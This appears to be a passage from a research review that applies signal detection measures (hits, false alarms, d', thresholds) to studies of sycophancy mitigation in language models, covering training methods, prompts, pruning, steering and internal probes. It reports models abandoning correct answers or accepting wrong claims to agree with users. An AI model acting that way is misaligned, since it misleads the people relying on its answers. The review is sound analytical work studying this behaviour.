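*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to users who are right. The test used 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, each followed by a tentative message from the user giving the correct answer. After ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy, in the style of Wei and colleagues, three 7-billion-parameter models accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections.

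Their own method, SMART, first uses a search procedure to explore many lines of reasoning for each question, scoring each step by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these lines of reasoning, rewarding useful steps as well as correct final answers. Each table cell lists results for LLaMA2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, in that order.

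| Remedy | Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% / 8% / 12% | not reported |
| Prompt to think step by step | 4% / 9% / 8% | 75% / 61% / 73% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20% / 24% / 22% | 35% / 27% / 47% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 28% / 31% / 37% | 48% / 36% / 50% |
| SMART | 48% / 43% / 50% | 72% / 65% / 80% |

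The difference between the step-by-step prompt and ordinary fine-tuning looks much like a difference in threshold. Models given the prompt accepted most suggestions, right or wrong, and fine-tuned models accepted fewer of both. SMART did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures in all three models, so it seems to have improved the models' discrimination as well as changed their threshold.

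But there are no acceptance rates for the untreated models, so we can't tell whether SMART made them more or less open to corrections. We also can't get F from the accuracies in the first column, because the original models got only 48% to 57% of these questions right even without a suggestion from the user, so some of their errors had nothing to do with the user. The right and wrong suggestions also came from different sets of questions.

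SMART may also have taught the models to answer better in general. When a user disputed its answer, the trained Qwen2.5 scored 59.6%, slightly above the original model's 57.8% without any challenge. Knowing more would help a model judge users' claims, even if it treated users no differently. The effect of the training also depended somewhat on the wording of the challenge. The trained LLaMA2 scored 51.6% after the standard challenge and 38.9% after "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect".

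### Resisting pressure and using evidence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of preference training, a method that shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely. The first version taught the model to keep a right answer under pressure, the second taught it to correct a wrong answer when given evidence, and the third combined the two. They trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions from four datasets, which cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and mathematics problems (AQuA).

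In the pressure test, the user named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the evidence test, the model received evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as something the user thought. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Right answers given up under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a note | Wrong answers corrected when the user gave the evidence |
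|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Using evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training against pressure made the model much less likely to change its answer for either reason. We can't tell from the percentage-point changes whether it also lost discrimination, because the effect on d' depends on the starting rates. Ma and colleagues report those only for a different set of questions. Suppose the hit rate (H) falls by 50 points and the false-alarm rate (F) by 33. If they started at .80 and .38, d' would barely change, from 1.15 to 1.12. If they started at .60 and .90, it would fall from −1.03 to −1.46.

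Training on both worked better. On EX-FEVER, Llama-3.1 gave up fewer right answers and corrected more wrong ones, which a threshold shift can't explain. The same happened in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In the other seven, at least one of the three rates got worse. The nine successes show that the trade-off isn't inevitable, though Ma and colleagues emphasise that it can persist after joint training.

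It's less clear what the models learned to tell apart. The message that urged a wrong answer never contained evidence, and the message that supported a right answer always did. A model could do well on both tests by following reference notes and ignoring bare assertions, without judging whether either was correct. That policy would often be sensible but would fail against a misleading note. Testing for it would require notes that support wrong answers and bare assertions of right ones.

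Ma and colleagues also tried steering. They estimated one direction for giving in to pressure and one for using evidence, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. On TruthfulQA, 10 of 36 settings then improved both correction rates without making the model give in more, up from 5. But the test set had only 120 questions, and some of the gains were 1.3 percentage points, or a single question.

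*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design that comes closer to separating pressure from evidence. It gave models a passage supporting one side of a question or the other, while the user insisted on the same side in both cases. The training rewarded replies that stayed close to what the model had said about that passage without pressure. All five trained models changed their replies less under pressure and followed the passage more closely.

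These scores measure how far one text agrees with or contradicts another, so they can't be converted to H or F. The language model that calculated them also calculated most of the training rewards, which may make the method look better than it is. Somebody could still get H and F from the data by marking whether each reply sided with the user. Siding with the user would count as a hit when the passage supported the user and as a false alarm when it didn't.

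### Less trust in users, less trust in everyone

Anti-sycophancy prompts usually mention only the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether these prompts also make models ignore other sources. A claim came either from the user or from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. For half of the questions, the model had first answered correctly and the claim supported a wrong answer; for the other half, the model had first answered incorrectly and the claim supported the right answer.

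Two system prompts, tested on four frontier models and two small open models, lowered trust in both users and other sources, as did steering, which was tested on the open models. Across the settings tested, the two drops had a correlation of .87 in the frontier models and .90 in the open ones.

This is less surprising if models treat a user's claim as one more piece of evidence, and other results in the same work support that view. Models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. It made little difference whether the model expected the user to see its answer.

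The untreated models also differed greatly in how they responded to claims. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and the other source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%. We can measure how well each model separated the two by treating claims from the trustworthy source as signal trials and claims from the user as noise trials:

Opus 5: z(.27) − z(.21) = 0.19

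Sonnet 5: z(.98) − z(.78) = 1.28

Opus was much less willing to follow anyone (c of 0.71, compared with −1.41 for Sonnet), but it made little distinction between a user and an expert. Sonnet made a larger distinction, although its figure is imprecise, since the separation would be 1.11 if the rate for trustworthy sources were 97% instead of 98%.

The separation doesn't measure how well either model tells right claims from wrong ones. Half of the claims from each source were right, so a model that always recognised the right answer would accept half the claims from both and get a separation of 0. A model that ignored nearly all claims would also get a low separation. Opus's low acceptance rates suggest that it does this, but the published averages don't show which claims it accepted.

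Shapira and colleagues tested another remedy, setting 1,000 of a model's billions of weights to zero, and reported the results separately for right and wrong claims. They chose weights whose removal should make sycophantic replies less likely without changing ordinary answers. The next table shows how much a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after pruning.

| Model | Speaker | Claim is right: before | After | Claim is wrong: before | After |
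|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | User | 5.91 | 2.95 | 5.59 | 3.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | User | 19.06 | 13.29 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reliable source | 24.86 | 18.72 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

Pruning made both models less responsive to every kind of claim. In Llama, the influence of correct users fell by 50% and that of incorrect users by 35%, so pruning weakened useful corrections more than mistaken ones. In Qwen, the figures were 30% and 42%. These averages have no measure of spread, so they aren't enough to calculate d', but they show no sign of a consistent gain in discrimination.

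Prompts can make a model less accurate even when nobody is pressing it for an answer. One of the two prompts asked the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to check users' claims before accepting them. On the wording used for pruning, it cut Llama's concessions to mistaken users from 57% to 22%, while pruning cut them to 38%. But the prompt also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 57% to 36%. Pruning left that score at 58%. The same prompt barely reduced Qwen's concessions, from 51% to 48%.

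When the user gave a reason for the wrong answer, Llama conceded 90% of the time without a remedy, 79% with this prompt and 55% after pruning. A bad argument is therefore a harder test than simple disagreement, and most of the studies here don't include one.

### Giving the model room to think

A much simpler remedy is to allow a longer reply. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, recorded their immediate answers, and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) before giving a final answer. One of the two question sets, ARC-Challenge, covers school science.

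Here H is the share of wrong answers that the model corrected, and F is the share of right answers that it gave up.

| Model | Questions | Token limit | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU | 96 | .123 | .084 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU | 1,024 | .432 | .136 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 96 | .218 | .130 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 1,024 | .431 | .126 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
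| OLMo-2-7B | MMLU | 256 | .273 | .169 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| OLMo-2-7B | MMLU | 1,024 | .337 | .197 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | ARC-Challenge | 96 | .213 | .036 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | .496 | .036 | 1.79 | 0.90 |

In the Qwen models, longer replies greatly increased the share of wrong answers that were corrected but had much less effect on the share of right answers that were lost. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B corrected more than twice as many wrong answers with longer replies and gave up the same share of right ones, which a threshold shift alone can't explain. OLMo's improvement is small enough to be due to chance.

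These d' values can be compared with each other but not with values from tests in which the user names an answer. Here the user says only that the model is wrong, so a model with three remaining options can switch from one wrong answer to another. H excludes these switches, while F includes every switch away from a right answer. A model that switched answers at random would therefore have a negative d' instead of 0.

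The gain may also have little to do with users. The models gave their first answers without any reasoning, so the challenge was their first chance to work through the question. Lee didn't test a neutral request to think again, which might have corrected as many wrong answers. Still, this is good evidence that limiting models to very short replies can understate how well they use a second chance. A sycophancy test that requires an immediate answer may miss most of the corrections.

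Lee also gives a rule for when such challenges improve accuracy. If the model is right on a share a of the questions before the challenge, the change in accuracy is

(1 − a)H − aF

This is positive when a is less than H/(H + F). For Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge with full replies, the limit was 93% and its initial accuracy was 86%, so challenges helped. For OLMo-2-7B on the same questions, the limit was 74% and its initial accuracy was 77%, so challenges seemed to hurt slightly, although the 1.2-point drop was within sampling error. The more often a model is right at first, the better it must discriminate for challenges to help.

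Steering didn't improve discrimination in the same way. In Qwen3-4B, a steering direction meant to stop the model from abandoning right answers cut the share it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy didn't change. Lee then applied the direction only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right, which raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. A perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9 points, so the gain was limited by how well the classifier could tell right answers from wrong ones.

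### Training on good and bad persuasion

The most promising remedies train models to accept right answers as well as to resist wrong ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions, with each turn branching into several possible replies. The researchers scored each reply by counting the correct answers in it and in the later turns of its branch. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples where the model should accept persuasion and where it should resist.

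Half of the test conversations began with a right answer and then offered a wrong one, and the other half did the reverse. In the table, a false alarm is any failure to keep the right answer. The rates are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Training | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | .66 | .75 | −0.26 | −0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | Balanced | .59 | .47 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
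| Llama-3.1-8B | None | .59 | .73 | −0.38 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist only | .19 | .45 | −0.74 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | .60 | .38 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | .62 | .45 | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Accept only | .66 | .58 | 0.21 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist only | .14 | .49 | −1.08 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | .69 | .20 | 1.34 | 0.18 |

Balanced training raised d' by 0.6 to 0.9 in every model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it cut false alarms by more than half and slightly raised the hit rate. A drop in all-or-none deference can't explain this, because it would have left the ratio (1 − H)/(1 − F) unchanged, and the ratio fell from .71 to .39.

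In a separate test, the larger Llama's accuracy before any challenge was 73% with and without the training, so the training did not simply teach it more trivia. After the user said "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original model's accuracy fell to 40%, while the trained model's stayed at 73%.

The exact size of the gain is less certain. If a model gives some third answer, or none, the test counts a false alarm in one half and a miss in the other. Training that only made answers clearer would therefore raise d'. This problem is obvious in the resist-only results, where some training runs produced models that refused to answer. The test conversations also came from the same procedure as the training data, so part of the gain may be specific to that kind of debate.

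There is some evidence that it carries over. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired the larger Llama with the 8-billion-parameter one, which had not been given the training, on questions that require several steps of common-sense reasoning. Before the training, the pair's average final accuracy was 78.5% when the smaller model answered first and 73.2% when the larger one did. Afterwards, the figures were 77.7% and 78.5%. The larger model had apparently become less likely to abandon a right answer when the weaker one disagreed.

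The probabilities that the trained 8-billion-parameter model gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted nearly all of its decisions to switch. How confident the other speaker sounded did not significantly improve the predictions. This is what we would expect if the model weighs its own evidence instead of deferring to the speaker. But the analysis didn't include the untrained model, so it can't show that the training caused this behavior.

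Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, ran a similar experiment with longer arguments. Over three turns, a user told Llama-3.1-8B that a given answer was correct, usually adding evidence, an expert's view or an emotional appeal. The format was the same for right and wrong answers, unlike in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Tan, Chin and colleagues tested three remedies: a prompt telling the model to be cautious and critical, training it only to resist wrong answers, and training it to accept right ones as well. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge, and from SALAD-Bench, where the right answer is always the safe one.

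| Questions | Remedy | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | None | .987 | .967 | 0.41 | −2.04 |
| MMLU-Pro | Cautious prompt | .986 | .948 | 0.57 | −1.91 |
| MMLU-Pro | Resist only, a fifth of the data | .923 | .721 | 0.84 | −1.00 |
| MMLU-Pro | Resist only, all the data | .144 | .066 | 0.44 | 1.29 |
| MMLU-Pro | Resist and accept | .894 | .735 | 0.62 | −0.94 |
| SALAD-Bench | None | .717 | .942 | −1.00 | −1.07 |
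| SALAD-Bench | Cautious prompt | .873 | .811 | 0.26 | −1.01 |
| SALAD-Bench | Resist only, a fifth of the data | .648 | .136 | 1.48 | 0.36 |
| SALAD-Bench | Resist only, all the data | .012 | .007 | 0.22 | 2.36 |
| SALAD-Bench | Resist and accept | .703 | .140 | 1.62 | 0.27 |

On MMLU-Pro, full resist-only training produced a nearly pure threshold shift. False alarms fell from 97% to 7%, but accepted corrections also fell, from 99% to 14%, and d' hardly changed. Distillation from a steered model had a similar effect on readiness to act.

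Training on both kinds of persuasion avoided this extreme, but on MMLU-Pro it did no better than training on a fifth of the resist-only data. With that smaller set, the model accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than with the full combined training. The examples of accepting corrections may therefore have helped mostly by keeping the threshold from rising too far, which less training also does.

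It isn't certain that either kind of training improved discrimination on these questions. The untreated model accepted almost everything, so its d' of 0.41 depends on very few refusals. If it had accepted about 24 more of the roughly 2,850 right answers that users urged, its d' would have been 0.8, about the same as after the small dose. Untreated GPT-4o had a d' of 1.02 on MMLU-Pro and GPT-4o-mini had 1.24, so none of these remedies brought Llama up to their level.

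The gains on SALAD-Bench are much larger but harder to interpret. A model that learned to prefer safe answers would accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones even if it ignored the user's argument. The combined training raised accuracy before any persuasion from 72% to 89%, so the model had clearly learned something about which answers are safe. This rise also means that H and F are computed on different sets of questions before and after training.

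Tan and colleagues added the cautious prompt only after the first answers, so it didn't change them. On SALAD-Bench it raised H and lowered F while leaving c almost unchanged, whereas the evidence instruction and the independence prompt mostly moved thresholds. But telling a model to be cautious may just make it favour the safe option, and the same prompt did little on MMLU-Pro. A fairer test would include questions where the user wrongly urges the more cautious answer.

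### The remedies compared

Changes in the table are in percentage points, from the untreated model to the treated one unless the row says otherwise.

| Remedy | Change in H | Change in F | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (Wei and colleagues) | Cannot be computed | Fell | Threshold and sensitivity cannot be separated |
| SMART, compared with ordinary fine-tuning (Beigi and colleagues) | +33 to +37 | Probably fell; cannot be computed | Probably better discrimination; change from the untreated model cannot be computed |
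| Training against pressure, Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER (Ma and colleagues) | −49 to −54 | −33 | Less willing to change its answer; d' cannot be computed |
| Training on pressure and evidence, same test (Ma and colleagues) | +1 to +10 | −26 | Better at separating evidence from bare assertion; d' cannot be computed |
| Separate rewards for resisting pressure and following evidence (Mohsin and colleagues) | Cannot be computed | Cannot be computed | Both behaviours improved on text-similarity scores |
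| Prompts and steering (Shapira and colleagues) | Cannot be computed | Cannot be computed from the pooled rates | Less trust in users and in reliable sources |
| Pruning (Shapira and colleagues) | Cannot be computed; right claims had less influence | −20 for Llama, −22 for Qwen | Less responsive to all claims; no consistent gain in discrimination |
| Longer replies, Qwen3-4B on MMLU (Lee) | +31 | +5 | Better discrimination (d' 0.22 to 0.93), perhaps from reasoning alone |
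| Steering, Qwen3-4B (Lee) | −12 | −6 | Almost never changes its answer; no gain in accuracy |
| Balanced training, Llama-3.1-70B (Stengel-Eskin and colleagues) | +7 | −26 | Better discrimination (d' 0.41 to 1.34); the strongest case |
| Resist-only training, MMLU-Pro (Tan and colleagues) | −84 | −90 | Almost entirely a threshold shift (d' 0.41 to 0.44) |
| Resist-and-accept training, MMLU-Pro (Tan and colleagues) | −9 | −23 | Mostly a threshold shift; any gain in d' is uncertain |
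| Resist-and-accept training, SALAD-Bench (Tan and colleagues) | −1 | −80 | Large gain in d', but a preference for safe answers could produce it |

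## Measurements inside the model

A model's answers can't show whether training raised its d' by giving it better evidence or by improving its use of the same evidence. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also record its internal state, the thousands of numbers each layer computes at each word of a prompt.

### What a probe adds

A probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers that make up a model's internal state. The researcher runs the model on claims labelled true or false, records its internal state for each one, and finds the weighted sum of the numbers that best separates the true claims from the false ones. The probe then scores new claims, and the researcher can calculate an ROC curve and d' from those scores, as with any other ratings.

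A second measurement is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answer words, such as "yes" and "no". These log-odds work as a graded rating, so researchers can compute an ROC area from them even if the model answers "yes" every time. Comparing the probe, the log-odds and the answers, each measured with and without pressure, helps to locate the fault.

| What the pressure did | d' of the probe | ROC area of the log-odds | Answers |
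|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the threshold | Unchanged | Unchanged | More (or fewer) hits and false alarms |
| Made the model ignore its evidence | Unchanged | Lower | Lower d' |
| Damaged the evidence | Lower | Lower | Lower d' |

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a model whose answers got worse while information about its errors remained detectable inside it. Switching the model to a longer "thinking" mode cut its accuracy on ordinary problems from 29% to 13%, but the area under the ROC curve for a probe that detected errors changed by no more than 0.004.

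A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. The probe learns from the correct labels, which the model never sees, and it may pick up something that plays no part in the answer. Shapira and colleagues tested the effect of pruning weights because an internal state can predict a behaviour without causing it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) points out that truth probes may also respond to something other than truth, such as how coherent or likely a statement is.

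### A threshold that hid the answer

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme threshold in a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model had to judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from logical premises. Half were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, so H and F were both 1 and its answers didn't show how well it could discriminate.

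The log-odds favoured "yes" on every trial, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above the point at which the answer would change. However, their ROC area was .89 (d' of about 1.7), and a probe reached .96 (d' of about 2.5). Moving the cutoff by an amount estimated from other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average moved almost exactly to the cutoff and accuracy rose to 82%, but the ROC area rose only from .88 to .89. The examples mostly moved the model's threshold, although the accuracy gain alone would suggest that they had taught it some logic.

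Some of the probe's success did not depend on logic, because many of the false conclusions were implausible in themselves. A probe trained on prompts without the premises still reached .82. When the false conclusions used the same words with their roles swapped, that probe fell to .59, while the probe trained on prompts with the premises stayed at .92.

Llama 3.3 70B conceded in at least 96% of the conversations that Basta and colleagues ran. Its weights are public, so a researcher could use Villuri and colleagues' method to check whether the model's log-odds for conceding were higher when the user was right. Villuri and colleagues didn't test user pressure themselves.

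Changing the cutoff can't fix every failure. When Qwen3-4B had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no", its ROC area fell to .03 for one order of the options, meaning that it ranked almost every invalid conclusion above almost every valid one.

### Answers that are worse than chance

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock compared six open base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their versions post-trained as assistants, and found many milder reversals. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. "AI" was the positive response, and d' was calculated from the area under the ROC curve for the log-odds. The table gives the median for the probes and the average of the six models for the answers, all with the same prompt.

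| Texts | Probe d' | Answer d', base | Answer d', post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The probes separated the texts well, but the model's answers hardly did. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the information was not deeply hidden.

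Post-training lowered d' by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). d' fell in all six model families, though by 0.10 or less in two of them. When two more versions of the prompt were included, the average fall was 0.29. However, d' fell under all three versions in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type, so any one model may differ from the average.

Some of the individual values were far below zero. Post-trained Qwen3-8B, for example, had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means that it favoured "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. A threshold shift can't cause this. If the evidence for "AI" is generally stronger on AI texts and the two curves have equal variance, a larger share of the AI texts lies above any threshold, so moving the threshold never makes H smaller than F. All-or-none deference can't cause it either, because it multiplies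 H − F by 1 − q, which can shrink the difference to zero but not reverse its sign.

When the variances are unequal, a d' calculated from a single pair of rates can be misleading. Suppose noise trials have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and signal trials have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With the threshold at 2, z(H) is −3 and z(F) is −2, so d' is −1 even though the evidence is stronger on signal trials. The area under the full ROC curve is still .67. Laubrock used the full area, so an extreme threshold can't explain the negative values.

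In a pilot test of commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 each labelled at most 16% of the AI chat messages as AI, so by that measure they looked equally poor at recognising them. But the area under the ROC curve for their confidence ratings was .20 to .34 for GPT-5.4-mini, depending on the prompt, and .69 to .90 for Opus. Opus could distinguish the AI messages but had a strict threshold for labelling them as AI, while GPT-5.4-mini tended to rank messages in the wrong order.

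A model may give reversed judgments because it applies a rule that is wrong for the texts, rather than because it has the right answer and reports the opposite. Most of the post-trained models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI writing, but the human messages in these chats contained more of them. A probe trained on the newspaper segments made a similar mistake on the chats, with a median d' of −0.46 in the Gemma models.

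### Post-training that repaired the answers

Judging negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", gave the opposite result. With 748 pairs of true and false statements, the highest measurable d' was 4.54.

| Model | Probe d', base | Answer d', base | Answer d', post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
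| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probe's score was at its maximum in all six base models, but four of them gave much poorer answers. Post-training improved the answers of all four to match the probe. The two Gemma base models are weaker evidence because they assigned most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

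The Apertus and OLMo 2 base models answered "False" almost every time, which reflects an extreme threshold, and their evidence also ranked true and false statements poorly. In both models, a probe trained on ordinary statements gave reversed scores for negated ones, as if the word "not" were missing. Moving the threshold would have made these models say "True" more often without making them better at telling true statements from false ones.

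### Telling a model how common AI texts are

Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were written by AI. Across 72 comparisons of the two prompts, d' changed by 0.14 on average. The 80% prompt moved c towards "AI" in 48 comparisons, reliably in 42. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts, so c couldn't move.

An ideal observer would adjust the log-odds of every text by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two prompts. The base models adjusted them by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models overreacted, with adjustments of 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this overreaction reflects a general change, since the post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds for the texts themselves. The adjustment also depended on the prompt's wording, and in Gemma 3 4B it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt stated the share of human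 texts first.

The adjustment also varied more from text to text after post-training. A constant adjustment moves only the threshold, but an uneven one can change which texts have the strongest evidence, and so change d'. When a model learns that a user is usually right, the ideal adjustment is also constant, but the model's actual adjustment could be uneven and change d' in the same way.

### Swapping internal states between models

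Laubrock used activation patching, which replaces part of one model's internal state with the corresponding part from another, to find where post-training had its effect. He swapped states between base models and the same models after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

On the textbook summaries, fine-tuning lowered the d' of Apertus from 0.43 to −0.04. Halfway through the network, replacing the base model's states for the text with the fine-tuned model's left d' at 0.43. Replacing its states for the words after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, lowered d' to −0.42. The reverse swap at those words raised the fine-tuned model's d' to 0.41. At this depth, then, the difference was in how the model used the text to answer the question. Because −0.42 is well below either model's own score, the swap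 itself must have had some effect, so the exact figures need caution.

Fine-tuning sometimes changed the evidence as well. For negated statements in OLMo 2, transferring only the fine-tuned model's states for the statement, at layer 12 of 32, gave the base model 82% of the improvement in d'. In Apertus, transferring the statement's states never gave more than 23%. The same improvement in d' can therefore come from different changes in different models.

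To test whether labelled examples could change how a model uses its evidence, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgments of whether AI wrote particular news texts. The labels were correct in one version and random in another.

| Test texts | Answer d', correct labels | Answer d', random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news collection | 4.28 | 0.13 |
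| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of news and textbooks but made its judgments of chats worse than chance. Probes could still identify the AI chats about as well as before, with a d' of 1.32 versus 1.42 in the base model. The model had learned to use the signs of AI writing found in news, and in chats those signs led to the wrong answer. Its answers on individual chats correlated at .68 with the scores of a probe trained on news.

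The same caution applies to sycophancy training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced training greatly increased d', but it may still have lowered d' for other kinds of persuasion.

### When a user pushes a wrong answer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for where inside a model a user's opinion takes effect. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions, with and without a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's suggested answer was always wrong, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

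For two of the models, Wang and colleagues then estimated which answer each layer favoured by applying the model's final output step to that layer's internal state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early layers had no clear preference. Around layers 16 to 19, the model began to favour the right answer if the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer if they had. They conclude that the opinion overrides what the model has learned.

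Their measure can't distinguish an override from a threshold shift, because it rescales the scores of the four options so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose the right answer scores 4 and the others score 1, 1 and 0. If the user's opinion adds 5 to a wrong answer that scored 1, the rescaled score of the right answer drops from 1 to 0.67, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. Testing cases where the user is right would show whether the opinion adds the same amount to a correct answer, and a probe could show whether the right answer was still detectable.

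They also swapped internal states between the two prompts. Inserting the state from the prompt without an opinion cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. This confirms that the states affect the answer. But the swap was at layer 32, the model's last, where the answer is nearly settled, so it reveals little about what happened in earlier layers.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that some of the attention heads linked to abandoning a right answer drew on the user's disagreement while the model was answering. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, so this may be how the disagreement reaches the answer. The model could be using the disagreement as new evidence or simply as a reason to agree, and the source of the information doesn't show which.

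In models that reason before answering, the evidence can change as they write. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) studied four such models on school science questions that they usually answered correctly. The user described a personal connection to the topic and then suggested a wrong answer. To measure each sentence's effect, the researchers had the model continue its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. They called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points.

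In one example, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested an answer involving tidal waves. The model initially favoured the right answer over the user's suggestion, with log-odds of +5.4. After the model wrote a sentence mentioning the village, the log-odds fell to −2.4. Each sentence the model writes becomes part of its input, so this one added to the evidence against the right answer.

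Probes detected the anchors with 73% to 78% balanced accuracy at the end of the anchor sentence, compared with 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and isn't determined by the prompt. That fits the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where accuracy rose from 55% to 73%. But in the smallest Qwen model it rose only from 68% to 77%, so about two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing was there before the model had written anything.

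In one case, Falcon-H1R, a classifier that saw only the written text outperformed the probe by 8.7 percentage points, while in the Llama model the probe did better by 15.2 points. Because the user never suggested a right answer, we can't tell whether the models got worse at judging the suggestions or became more willing to agree and wrote reasons to justify it.

Sycophancy may also have several internal forms. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed types across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the models' replies identified the type 57.8% of the time, while a probe on the internal states separated all three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. This is weaker evidence for distinct forms if the types came from different kinds of situation, because the probe could then have detected the situation from the prompt.

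### Probes that stop working during a conversation

A probe trained on isolated questions may give misleading scores after a long exchange with a user. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers. They then gave the model scripted conversations about its own consciousness or the spiritual power of chakras. By the end, the probe scored false answers about those topics as more factual than true ones, but it still worked on unrelated science questions.

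To control for simple role-play, the probe's training included prompts announcing that it was "opposite day", when the model should give wrong answers on purpose. The probe therefore had to use a signal that didn't depend on which answer the model was supposed to give.

The conversations may have changed the model's evidence about these topics, or the model may have begun to store the same information in a different form. If a second probe trained on states from such conversations can still separate true from false answers about the disputed topic, the information has survived and only the original probe has failed. Lampinen and colleagues found much weaker changes when the model read a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction, so the control conversations should match the real ones in format as well as topic.

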